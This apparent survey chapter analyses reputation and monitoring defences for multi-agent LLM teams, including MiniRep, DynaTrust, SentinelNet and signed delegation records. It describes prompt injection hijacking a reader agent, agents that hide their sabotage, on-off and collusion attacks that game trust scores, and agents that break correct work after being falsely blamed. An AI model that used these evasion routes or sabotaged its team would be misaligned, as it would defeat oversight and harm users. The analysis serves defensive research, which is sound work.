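| Judge's share | Compared with the average | 0.517 | 0.492 |

Comparing contributions with the average would not fix the undivided Shapley version, because the saboteurs would still gain and the coder would still lose. The comparison also makes a member with a small part in the work lose credibility whenever the team succeeds and gain it whenever the team fails. In the software team, this could happen to the reporter, which only tells the owner what the others did.

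### What the experiments found

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested teams of five, with two honest agents and three adversarial ones. The agents ran on one of three small models, Llama 3.2 (3B), Mistral (7B) or Qwen2.5 (7B), and the larger GPT-4o mini was the judge. In one arrangement, six randomly drawn links determined which agents could talk to each other on each question. In another, the agents formed a chain in order of credibility.

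The tests covered school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on maths and statistics (from MMLU), harder maths problems (MATH), and open research questions with no single right answer. The table gives accuracy with credibility scores and, in brackets, the difference in percentage points from the same coordinator without them.

| Model and arrangement | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH | Research questions |
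|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random links | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Llama, chain | 43.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 84.0 (+20) |
| Mistral, random links | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13.0 (+11) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 77.0 (−7) |
| Qwen, random links | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (not given) | 59.0 (+17) |
| Qwen, chain | 60.0 (+10) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90.0 (+5) |

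Credibility scores helped in 22 of the 24 cases, a good result for teams in which most agents were trying to mislead the rest. The large gains on research questions are harder to interpret, because the same judge trained the scores and marked the answers.

The gains were smaller when the agents worked without talking to each other, so that their contributions could be calculated using Shapley values. Llama teams gained 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU. The MATH result suggests that the program does not reverse credit as the printed rule would, since fewer than half of the MATH answers were at least partly right.

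Simple majority voting did better than credibility scores on GSM8K, even though three of the five voters were adversarial. Some adversarial agents eventually gave the right answer, either because honest agents had persuaded them or, as Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest, to hide what they were doing. Majority voting also avoids the errors a judge makes in working out which agents influenced a long chain of reasoning. On MMLU, credibility scores did best, followed by majority voting.

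In a separate MMLU test, accuracy stayed within two points of 31% with anywhere from one to four adversarial agents out of five, while the other methods never passed 24%. Guessing would get 25%, since MMLU questions have four options. Accuracy was low even with four honest agents, which suggests that the models' own weakness was a large part of the problem.

The system also did best in a chain with only one honest agent, but its agents were in order of credibility and the rival methods' agents were not, so the comparison varied both the method and the order of the agents.

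These agents were malicious members from the first question to the last, with prompts that told them to make a deliberate mistake, make it look plausible and hide their role. None of them had read injected text. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that real attackers may behave less predictably. The judge reads the whole conversation, so text planted there could affect the contributions it assigns, but the experiments did not test this.

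### How much depends on the judge

Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 (3B) as the judge lowered the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to about 35% if that drop is relative, or to about 22% if it is in percentage points. The weaker judge sometimes got the output format wrong, for example by returning two contribution scores for five agents.

GPT-4o mini often gave wrong programs the full reward of 1 when it judged answers to HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. On a sample of 50 problems, one Llama agent solved 32% before talking to the others and 16% afterwards. The team with credibility scores solved 16% in a chain and 12% with random links, so the user would have done better with one honest agent working alone. Running the tests, instead of asking a judge, would have shown whether each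 program worked.

The two worked examples in the appendix also raise doubts about how the judge divides blame. In each, one agent answered C throughout, and C was the team's wrong final answer. The judge gave that agent an average contribution of 0.20 both times, and its score did not change. In one example, the agent whose score fell the most had switched to the right answer by the end. It had backed C earlier and may have influenced others, but the judge treated it more harshly than the agent that never changed its answer.

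A judge's mistakes slow down learning even when they are too rare to reverse it. For example, a team might have two honest agents and three saboteurs, all starting with a credibility of 0.5. The saboteurs agree on a wrong answer every time, and the judge always divides responsibility for the result equally among them, assigning none to the honest agents. Under the rule that fits the recorded scores, the honest pair outweighs the saboteurs after 13 questions if the judge recognises every wrong answer. If it marks a quarter of the wrong answers as right, this takes about 25 questions. If it marks more than half of them as right, the saboteurs gain credibility.

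*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends building a judge's error rates into the calculation instead of treating its verdicts as correct. A team could estimate those rates by having people check a sample of answers, though the judge might make different mistakes when someone is trying to fool it.

### Could the judge do the task itself?

If the judge has to be that good, the user might do better to give it the task and not use a team. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own system, and they criticise an earlier one for relying on a stronger model for its final check. The objection is stronger because their system calls the judge twice for each question, once to rate the answer and once to divide the credit, when the judge might have answered the question in one call.

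The objection fails when checking is much easier than solving. *Grading the Graders* (2026) suggests identifying such cases by asking where a judge's knowledge of the truth comes from. If it comes from an answer key, even a judge of modest ability can be reliable. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 received the correct answers to maths problems and only had to decide whether other models' answers matched. On about 70,000 answers that a simple program could also mark, GPT-5 and the program agreed 99.31% of the time.

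Judging the reasoning behind an answer is harder than marking the answer itself. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini was nearly perfect at marking final answers, but a single judge that assessed whole solutions agreed poorly with people. Splitting the job among specialised judges, including four that each looked for one type of faulty step, brought the results much closer to people's.

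Without an answer key, a judge may have to be about as capable as the solver. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) gave models pairs of solutions to olympiad maths problems, one correct and one with an obvious fallacy. Only two models picked the correct one more often than chance, by 7 and 2 percentage points. The models date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model that struggles to solve a problem can also struggle to check a solution to it.

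A newer judge, GPT-5.4, did better at checking answers against a text than at judging correctness in general. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policy, compared GPT-5.4's marks with those of human raters on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge had the source text, so it could check whether the text supported an answer, and its average mark for this was only 0.035 above the humans'. Its average mark for correctness was 0.2 above theirs, and its agreement with them on individual answers was only slightly better than chance.

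Ebrahimi and colleagues got their best results on maths problems for which the judge had reference solutions, which made answers easy to check. Teams rarely have such solutions for real work. A team could learn credibility scores on practice questions with known answers and then use those scores on real work, but they would only reflect how members behaved during practice.

Tests and measurements can replace an answer key for some jobs. The software team can open the generated PDFs and compare the totals with the orders, which is far easier than writing the program. If a similar check exists for each member's work, the team can rate the members directly and has no joint credit to divide. Shapley values and contribution scores are most useful when the team can check only the combined result. Even then, a hijacked reader that recommended the outsider's package would get a large share of the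 credit, because the invoices would be correct.

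## When a trusted member turns, or several conspire

Even if the software team's raters gave every bad summary a bad mark, the reader would still have the score it earned before an outsider hijacked it. How long the team keeps trusting it depends on how the score weighs old results against new ones. It also depends on whether other members have been hijacked, because hijacked members can praise one another or outvote the rest.

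### Why a good record says little about hijacking

Reputation works when a member's conduct is stable. Its results depend on its model, instructions and tools, which change slowly, so past results are a fair guide to future ones. A coder whose programs failed 60% of the time last month will probably do about as badly this month.

This reasoning fails for hijacking because the fault begins with the injection, however well the reader performed before. If e is the reader's ordinary error rate and h is the chance that planted text hijacks it during the next task, the chance of a bad summary is h + (1 − h)e. A long record gives a good estimate of e but a much weaker one of h, which depends on what outsiders have planted on pages the reader hasn't opened yet.

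The record contains only weak evidence about h, even if raters notice every hijacking and outsiders attack at a steady rate. If planted text hijacked the reader in 15% of tasks, the reader would still get through 18 tasks untouched about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸). Outsiders also have a reason not to attack at a steady rate but to wait until the team trusts the reader, when it has the most influence.

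### Beta reputation and the price of forgetting

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online commerce that later systems still build on. In its simplest form it is:

score = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The extra numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a new member starts at 0.5 and a single success raises its score to 0.67 rather than 1. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The score is the average of that distribution.

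After 18 successes, the reader's score is 19/20, or 0.95. If every summary is bad from then on, 18 failures bring the score down to 0.5, and the 19th takes it below that, to 19/39, or 0.49. A member's score falls below 0.5 only once its failures outnumber its successes, so a reader with 200 good summaries could write 200 bad ones without crossing that line. DRF's corrected rule would take six rounds of worthless work to bring a member down from 0.9.

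ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the Beta model assumes each participant has a fixed chance of success. For a member like that, old results are as informative as new ones, and forgetting any would lose useful evidence. A hijacked member's chance of success changes, so its old results are less informative than its new ones, and there is reason to forget them.

The usual remedy is to discount old evidence. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the old counts of successes and failures by, say, 0.9. A success from ten rounds ago then counts for only 0.35, and the success count can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. After k failures in a row, a member with a long perfect record scores (10 × 0.9ᵏ + 1) / 12, which drops below 0.5 by the seventh failure, however long the record was.

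Discounting older results also causes more false alarms. An honest member that succeeds in 70% of its jobs has a score that settles near 0.7 without discounting, but discounting makes the score depend mostly on recent results, so an ordinary run of bad luck can take it below 0.5. The figures in the last column are approximations.

| Share of old evidence kept each round | Failures in a row that undo a long perfect record | How often the honest 70% member is below 0.5 |
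|---|---|---|
| All of it | One more than the number of successes | Almost never after 100 tasks |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.5% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 3.5% of the time |
| 0.8 | 4 | 11% of the time |

In a team of five such members, with a discount of 0.9, the chance that at least one honest member is below the planner's threshold at any moment is about 16% (1 − 0.965⁵, if their results are independent). A member that succeeds 90% of the time would almost never fall below it. Discounting therefore does the most harm where the work is hard and honest failures are common, and a planner that drops members for falling below the threshold will tend to lose the ones with the hardest jobs.

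### On-off attacks

In an on-off attack, a member behaves well until the team trusts it and then attacks. It can then repair its score by going back to good work. Under the plain Beta rule, a member can alternate good and bad jobs forever without its score dropping below 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, the score of an alternating member drops to 0.48 after each bad job. But if the member attacks only once in every three jobs, its score never falls below 0.61.

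One answer is to make trust harder to gain than to lose. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against members that wait before they attack, uses a Beta score in which each unsafe act counts as many failures. With a penalty of 5, for example, four failures would bring a member with 18 successes below 0.5, because 1 + 5 × 4 is more than 1 + 18. But an honest member would then need to succeed more than five times out of six to stay above 0.5 in the long run, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would end up at 0.44. *DynaTrust* can use a heavy penalty because it counts failed safety checks, which should be rarer among honest members than poor work is.

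No setting helps against an outsider who needs only one success.

### Collusion and EigenTrust

Collusion means that several compromised members act together. They may back the same wrong answer, or give each other high ratings and honest members low ones.

EigenTrust, like DRF, gives more weight to ratings from members that are themselves trusted. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where strangers could spread fake or infected files. Each participant subtracts its bad dealings with each partner from its good ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that its trust in others adds up to 1. If cᵢⱼ is the share of i's trust that goes to j, the overall trust in j is:

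wⱼ = 0.85 Σᵢ cᵢⱼ wᵢ + 0.15 pⱼ

Each member's trust value depends on everyone else's, so the program starts from equal values and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. The last term is a fixed share that doesn't depend on ratings. Zhang and colleagues used 0.15 and an equal split of the fixed share when they compared EigenTrust with MiniRep.

In the file-sharing simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues write that it is very effective against three kinds of malicious coalition but performs poorly against an attack that combines two kinds of malicious participant. To see how this can happen, suppose the outsider has hijacked both the reader and the reporter. The reader does good work and praises only the reporter, which does the harm and praises only the reader. The planner and the tester trust each other and the coder. The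 coder divides its trust equally among the planner, the tester and the reader, whose summaries it has found useful.

The coder is the only honest member that trusts the reader, and no honest member trusts the reporter. The pair still ends up with 64% of the team's trust, 33% for the reader and 31% for the reporter. The coder's trust flows to the pair, which passes it back and forth and returns none of it. If the coder stopped trusting the reader, the pair would still have 40%, because the fixed share gives every member an equal start. Giving the fixed share only to the three honest members would reduce the pair's trust to 40% with the coder's support and to zero without it, but the owner would have to know in advance which members were honest.

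### False identities and new names

In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under several false identities. Another survey, *SoK*, on agents that trade and make payments, warns that attackers can use these identities to manipulate reputation systems or to create fake trading records by trading with themselves.

Reputation makes this attack harder but doesn't prevent it. If three honest members have Beta scores of 0.95, their weighted votes add up to 2.85. An attacker whose new identities start at 0.5 needs six of them to win (3.0), compared with four if all votes were equal. The attacker could also raise each identity's score by first doing a few jobs well, and would then need fewer identities.

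An easier attack is to rejoin under a new name. A member with 18 successes and 40 failures has a Beta score of 0.32, while a newcomer has 0.5, so the member gains by leaving and rejoining. This limits how far a system can punish any member. Giving newcomers a lower starting score reduces the gain but also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. MiniRep starts its long-term quality score at 0.30, and a newcomer needs five tasks to reach 0.5 even if every answer gets full marks.

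Both attacks are mainly a danger in open markets, where strangers can register agents. The shop's owner creates all five members of the software team, so a planted forum post cannot add a sixth. But if the planner can start new sub-agents, as the lead session in Claude Code can, an outsider who hijacks the planner might get the extra votes by having it start more agents.

### Clone groups

A clone group can have the effect of a Sybil attack without any false identity. If the reader and three other members run on the same model and all see the planted forum post, text that hijacks one will often hijack the rest, without any outsider coordinating them. The survey of trading agents describes the same danger in markets, where an attacker can craft news that triggers many similar agents at once. Limits on individual agents don't prevent this, because the agents can do harm together while each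 stays within its own limits.

Just as agreement among clones is weak evidence of good work, their clean records are weak evidence that the team is safe. If five clones each complete 20 tasks on the same pages, they have passed closer to 20 independent tests of resistance to planted text than to 100. When one text works, it can turn several highly rated members at once, and a member on a different model that gives the right answer will look like the faulty one.

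MiniRep caps the combined weight of m clones at 1 + 0.15(√m − 1) times that of the strongest clone, so three equal clones count as 1.11 members and ten as 1.32. If four hijacked clones vote for the outsider's package and three members on different models vote against it, the clones win four to three under equal votes but lose 1.15 to 3 under the cap.

The cap can also help an attacker. If the four clones are honest and three compromised members run on three different models, the honest side loses by the same margin. Someone who builds malicious members can choose their models to exploit this, but an outsider who only plants text has no control over which models a team uses. The cap doesn't help a team that runs entirely on one model, because such a team has no independent member whose vote could count for more.

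### MiniRep

A system that relies only on history can't react until a trusted member has done damage. MiniRep also checks the member's current answer and can reduce that member's weight before the team decides. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a circle whose centre is at (3, −1). Three trusted agents turn malicious and answer (3, 1), while seven others answer correctly. If the three each have a weight of 1.0 and the seven each have a weight of 0.4, a vote weighted by history picks the wrong answer by 3.0 to 2.8.

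MiniRep gives each current answer a quality score. About three quarters of this usually comes from the small model that checks answers, and the rest mainly from agreement with the other answers. A second small model looks for signs of an attack, such as wording that tries to override instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees. The member's weight then becomes:

new weight = old weight × exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk) × penalties

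Suppose the malicious answers score 0.3 below the median for quality and have a risk of only 0.1, too low to set off the alarm. Each keeps 18% of its weight, so the combined weight of the three falls from 3.0 to 0.55. Honest answers of median quality and no risk keep their full combined weight of 2.8, so the team gets the circle right. If the alarm goes off, the risk rises to at least 0.9 and a further penalty divides the weight by 100, so the malicious answers count for almost nothing.

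The experiments used ten agents, three of them compromised, drawn from seven commercial models. Each method gave the agents weights, and most of them, including MiniRep, used answers from only seven agents. Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of strong and weak models, which agents they compromised, and the attack, for 112 conditions on each set of 100 tasks. They used seven attacks:

- The compromised agents all gave the same random wrong answer.
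- They searched for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage.
- They argued for the same wrong conclusion in different ways.
- They answered honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked on every task.
- They answered honestly for 30 tasks, after which only a chosen few attacked at a time.
- They changed one arithmetic operation in an honest answer.
- They changed one limit or fixed value in an honest answer.

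The tasks were competition maths problems (MATH), programming problems (HumanEval Pro), and short texts to label with the emotions they express (GoEmotions). The table gives average scores in percent, first without an attack and then under attack.

| Task | Equal votes | Beta | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25 → 43.75 | 55.25 → 54.37 | 56.00 → 42.01 | 66.75 → 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 → 51.75 | 76.75 → 73.87 | 76.50 → 77.92 | 77.75 → 78.15 |
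| GoEmotions, all labels right | 18.50 → 10.71 | 21.50 → 19.59 | 17.75 → 12.42 | 21.75 → 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 → 27.89 | 35.89 → 34.87 | 35.32 → 28.53 | 34.42 → 33.94 |

MiniRep's clear success was on MATH, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. In programming, it led EigenTrust by only 0.23 points, too small a gap to mean much, and Beta did better on the emotions task when it was scored with partial credit. Even on MATH, MiniRep's advantage depended on having some capable agents to choose from. When all ten agents ran on the weaker models, it scored 35.71%, slightly below Beta's 36.04%.

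MiniRep's lead on MATH probably comes more from finding right answers than from stopping attackers. It was 7.5 points ahead of the best rival without an attack and 7.6 points ahead under attack. Under attack, at least one malicious answer entered its group of seven on 51% of tasks, compared with 31% for Beta. When that happened, a malicious answer became the team's answer 26% of the time under MiniRep and 41% under Beta. Multiplying these averages suggests that the team gave a malicious answer on roughly 13% of tasks with either method.

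The alarm missed most attacks. On MATH it flagged about 35% of malicious answers and 9 to 10% of the others. In programming it caught only 9 to 10% of malicious answers, with false alarms on 5%. The model that estimates correctness contributed much more than the alarm. On MATH it rated 98% of malicious answers as poor, but it also gave that rating to about 45% of the other answers, many of which may have been wrong.

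Zhang and colleagues trained both models without the last two attacks, which make small changes to honest answers. On MATH, MiniRep scored 61.00% and 62.38% against these unseen attacks, about the same as against the five it had trained on.

The experiment favoured the defence in other ways, besides giving it the list of clone groups it needs. MiniRep's alarm can flag at most three of ten valid answers, and the system uses seven agents; both numbers suit a test with exactly three attackers. Zhang and colleagues also ran no debate rounds, so compromised agents could submit wrong answers but could not persuade or infect the honest ones.

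### Does classical reputation transfer to debate?

Zhang and colleagues argue that older reputation systems "do not transfer to multi-agent debate" for two reasons. First, these systems need to rate each agent's contribution, but the only visible outcome of a debate is the joint answer. Second, they assume that honest behaviour eventually produces visibly good outcomes, but a successful attack on a debate produces a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

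Their own results only partly support the claim that reputation systems such as Beta and EigenTrust don't transfer. On MATH, Beta, a rule from 2002, lost less than one point under attack, while equal voting lost 15.5. In programming, EigenTrust did slightly better under attack than without one.

The older rules did so well partly because the experiment solved the first problem for them by giving every reputation system quality scores after each task. These scores came from the small model that MiniRep uses to check answers. The results therefore suggest that the older rules still work when something can judge each agent's answer, but they don't show how Beta would do with feedback from the joint answer alone, which is the situation Zhang and colleagues describe.

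The comparison is also a weak test of EigenTrust's main idea, which is to give more weight to the opinions of trusted agents. Agents in the experiment did not rate each other, so Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same opinions, taken from the shared quality scores. Weighting identical opinions differently changes nothing, so the formula reduces to 0.85 times the shared opinion plus the fixed share. If no agent's good marks outweigh its bad ones, all agents get equal weight. This may have happened often on MATH, where EigenTrust scored 42.01% under attack and a method that picked seven agents at random scored 43.48%.

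Beta resisted on-off attacks even though 18 successes take 19 failures to undo. In a test on programming problems, the strongest models were compromised and attacked on every task after the first 30. Equal voting scored 45%, Beta 75%, EigenTrust 78% and MiniRep 81%. Beta could react quickly because the experiment used the seven highest-ranked agents, with no fixed threshold. Suppose an attacker and an honest agent both have 27 successes in 30 tasks. If the attacker fails the next task and the honest agent passes it, their scores become 0.85 and 0.88, so the attacker already ranks lower. Ranking works well when the team has spare members for every job. The software team has only one reader, so the planner has nobody to rank it against.

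### Three other ways to watch a team

DynaTrust checks the instructions that members send each other. A small model passes the clearly harmless ones and sends the rest to a jury of trusted members with relevant roles. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The verdict decides whether the instruction goes through, and also raises or lowers the sender's trust score. When that score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the sender.

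Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust in four agent frameworks with five models, using five programming problems for every openly harmful request. It blocked 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter system that isolated a member after a single failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. With the stricter system, the share of tasks the team completed fell from 85.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust.

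Tracking each agent's history helped noticeably. Without the changing trust scores, the system blocked about 80% of attacks on average, and false alarms rose to between 6 and 7%. But history was slow to expose an attacker. In a run of 100 turns, an agent that mixed attacks with good work lost trust as early as turn 7, but the system didn't isolate it until turn 69. Until then, the checks on each instruction had to protect the team.

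Those checks are good at spotting requests that look harmful, but a recommendation for the outsider's PDF package doesn't look harmful. Li and colleagues leave unknown threats to future work. They also acknowledge that the jury works only if most jurors are honest, which is hard to ensure if the jurors are clones that have read the same page.

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, trained a small model to score messages in a debate. They used more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad messages from debates under three types of attack, and the model learned to score the good message in each pair higher. Members with this detector score everyone's messages in each round and permanently ignore the k lowest-scoring members.

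In teams of five honest and three adversarial agents, SentinelNet classified 85.9 to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the questions. A detector that never flagged any agent would classify 62.5% correctly, since five of the eight were honest. SentinelNet flagged 8 to 13% of the honest agents and missed 9 to 14% of the adversarial ones. The paper's abstract describes detection as "close to 100%" within two rounds, which these figures don't support.

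Feng and Pan also tried three attacks left out of training, one of them prompt injection. After three rounds, the teams answered 83 to 88% of questions correctly under these attacks, compared with 90 to 94% under the attacks used in training and 97 to 98% with no attack. The defence still worked against the new attacks, but less well. Feng and Pan discuss attackers that adapt to the detector, for example by imitating good messages, but did not test any.

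The exclusion rule excludes the k lowest-scoring members even when everyone is honest. If k is 3, the system will ignore three of eight honest members in the first round. This flaw doesn't show in a team with three known attackers. A team that is rarely attacked would need to set a minimum score and suspect only members who fall below it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, measure influence instead. An outside model marks each message +1 if the recipient's next output takes it up, −1 if the output contradicts it and 0 if it has little effect. In the last round, each member scores +1 if its answer matches the team's final answer and −1 if it doesn't. The system then works backward through the earlier rounds. It multiplies the mark on each message a member sent by the recipient's later score, and averages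 the results over all recipients to get the member's score for that round. It then averages each member's scores over all rounds and flags anyone whose result differs from the others' by at least 1.5 on average.

Wu and colleagues reason that an attacker's score stands out because it is very low if everyone contradicts the attacker and very high if everyone follows it. In a two-round debate with four honest members, an attacker that convinces nobody gets −1 and the others get +1, a difference of 2, so the system flags it. But if the attacker convinces everyone after the first round, it gets +1 and the honest members average 0, because the later answers contradict what they first said. The difference is then only 1, which is too small for the system to flag.

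The score does not depend on whether an answer is correct. An honest member that is the only one to give the right answer scores the same as a failed attacker, so the method would flag the one member of the software team that was not fooled by the forum post.

In the experiments, average detection rates ranged from 91 to 95% across questions, team structures and types of attack, including tests in which the structure and the targets kept changing. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate. Wu and colleagues report that in the roughly 7% of cases where the method missed the attacker, it picked out misled members, the ones the attack had affected most. The method doesn't require training a detector on particular attacks, but Wu and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.5 because it worked best in these experiments, so the method might do worse elsewhere.

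| System | What it observes | Detection | False alarms | Tested on attacks outside its training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniRep | Current answers, agreement between them, and history | 9–36% of malicious answers | 5–13% of other answers | Yes, two types |
| DynaTrust | Instructions between members, and history | 92.4% of attacks | 2.2% of harmless tasks | No, left to future work |
| SentinelNet | Messages in a debate | 86–91% of adversarial agents | 8–13% of honest agents | Yes, three types |
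| Node evaluation | Whose messages influence the final answer | 91–95% on average | Not in the main results | No training, but threshold chosen on the same tests |

The rows measure different things, so they don't rank the systems. MiniRep had the lowest detection rate but still protected the team's answers well, because it can reduce the weight of a poor answer without classifying its author as an attacker.

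Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. In DynaTrust's tests, one task in six was an attack, so about 89% of its alarms would have been correct. If one task in 1,000 were an attack and the rates stayed the same, only about 4% would be. A member's history helps separate real alarms from false ones if the attacker strikes repeatedly. An honest member with a 2.2% chance of a false alarm on each task would have only about a 0.1% chance of setting off three or more in ten tasks, so three alarms would be strong evidence against a member. But a reader that recommends a bad package once sets off at most one alarm, which looks the same as a false one.

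## Finding which member is responsible

A correct alarm helps only if the team lowers the right member's score. Attribution, or working out which member caused a failure, is hard because a fault often first appears in the work of a member that did nothing wrong.

Suppose the reader and the coder have each succeeded in all 18 of their jobs, so both have a Beta score of 0.95. An outsider who wants shops to abandon a rival's PDF package plants text that makes the reader misreport how the package adds tax. The coder follows the reader's summary, so the program gets the invoice totals wrong and the tester rejects it. Nobody rechecks the summary, which the coder had accepted as good work.

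| Jobs affected | Reader's score | Coder's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 19 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

After 19 such jobs, the coder's reputation is below the planner's threshold of 0.5. The planner replaces it, and the new coder fails in the same way. If the team weights ratings by reputation, the coder's complaints about the reader have also counted for less and less. If the team had traced the first six failures to the summaries, the reader would have the reputation of 0.73 and the coder would still have 0.95.

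Misplaced blame can also lead agents to damage good work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents correct, finished work and then a message that falsely blamed it for a later problem. The agents could not tell from their files whether the claim was true, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Of 14 recent models running in Claude Code, the worst damaged the correct work in 60% of runs. In one case an agent recognised that deleting a website's security certificate setting would disable secure connections, and deleted it anyway. A coder falsely told that its tax code is wrong might likewise break it.

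### What counts as the cause

Researchers define the "responsible" member differently. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a common definition, in which the decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For the wrong invoices, that error is the reader's summary. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. The reader's summary was not that step, because the coder could still have checked the package's manual. This definition therefore blames a later member, whoever missed the last chance to catch the mistake.

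Both answers are useful, but a reputation system that mixes them will punish different members for the same kind of fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that a failure can have several reasonable attributions, and its benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases allows for them. The origin of the false fact matters most for finding a hijacked member. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) traces the data back to the step where good inputs first became a bad result. This separates the member that produced a false fact from those that worked correctly with it, and the method assigns no blame for errors that a later step repaired.

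Guo and colleagues do something similar at each handover. Their program estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used that material faithfully. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The check attributes the error to that agent. In the software team, it should not attribute the error to the coder, which used the summary exactly as written.

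On 1,228 failed runs, this method identified the right agent 66.8% of the time on average and the right step 57.6% of the time. That was the best average among eight methods, all using the same underlying model. A reputation system that relied on this method would blame the wrong member for about one failure in three.

### One malicious agent in a chain of delegation

Laws and colleagues report a much higher figure, 98%, for deliberate attacks. They studied chains in which each agent does part of a task, decides what remains, and passes that to an agent of its choice. Different people may run the agents, and nobody sees the whole task.

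Laws and colleagues tested teams of four agents, running on either GPT-6.1 Sol or the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks came from HiddenBench, which splits the facts needed for an answer among the agents so that no agent can solve the task alone. For every attack, they ran 20 tasks five times each, with one agent chosen at random as the attacker.

| What the malicious agent did | Effect with GPT-6.1 Sol | Effect with Qwen3.8-27B |
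|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a wrong answer | 100% of tasks failed | 100% |
| Told another agent to give a wrong answer | 86% failed | 91% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% failed | 86% |
| Rewrote the user's task | 100% failed | 100% |
| Altered the list of finished work | 43% failed | 56% |
| Always chose the least capable agent | 3.7 times the input tokens | 1.6 times |
| Kept sending work out and asking for it back | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |
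| Padded the task with extra text | 7.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Declared itself the coordinator | 5.8 times | 4.1 times |
| Asked one agent for its stored tasks | 94% of relevant ones leaked | 55% |
| Asked every agent for its stored tasks | 93% leaked | 55% |
| Asked which model another agent ran on | 66% leaked | 52% |
| Asked for another agent's instructions | 1% leaked | 33% |

The failure rates include only tasks that the team solved when there was no attacker, and only runs in which the malicious agent took part. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the malicious agent took part in 63 to 74% of runs, so even if it made all of those runs fail, about three in ten would be unaffected. Leakage measures how closely the stolen text matched the original.

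The hijacked reader's attack on the coder corresponds to the false intermediate result. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this was one of the least reliable ways to make a task fail, because later agents sometimes recovered. But it helps the attacker by having another agent deliver the wrong answer.

### The signed record

To find the attacker afterwards, Laws and colleagues have the agents build a record that nobody can change without being detected. The record relies on two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check.

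The user signs the original task, along with a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. Agent i then sends the next agent this message and its signature:

mᵢ = (ID, tsᵢ, i, D, Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁, Q_c, Q_r, P, H(mᵢ₋₁)), σᵢ = Sign(H(mᵢ))

ID identifies the task, tsᵢ is the time, i is the step number, and D is the deadline. Aᵢ and Aᵢ₊₁ are the sender and recipient, Q_c is the work the sender did, Q_r is the work it passes on, and P is the list of allowed agents. The last item, H(mᵢ₋₁), links each message to the previous one by including that message's hash.

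An auditor can then run these checks on the whole record:

| Check | What it proves if it passes |
|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of the sender's key signed exactly this message |
| Hash of the previous message | The sender was continuing exactly that earlier message |
| Task ID, deadline and allowed agents | Nobody changed the limits that the user set |
| Senders, recipients and step numbers | Each step came from the agent the previous one chose, and none is missing |
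| Times | The recorded times are in order and before the deadline |
| Final message | The last agent addressed a result to the user |

Suppose the third agent tries to hide what the second agent did. If it edits the second agent's message, the signature on that message no longer matches. If it drops the message and links its own to the first message instead, the first message still names the second agent as the recipient.

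Some violations can be traced to one agent. If an agent signs a message with an altered deadline, the signed message is evidence against it. Signing two different messages for the same step of the same task is also evidence, since an honest agent never does this.

Other violations implicate a pair of agents. If the coder rejects a message from the reader because the signature is invalid, the reader may have sent a bad signature or the coder may be lying about what it received. No third party saw the message arrive, so the auditor blames both. When a task misses its deadline, the auditor collects the longest valid record it can find and blames the last sender and the intended recipient. Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of the pair must be malicious, but the proof assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive. On a real network, a lost message could lead the auditor to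 blame two honest agents.

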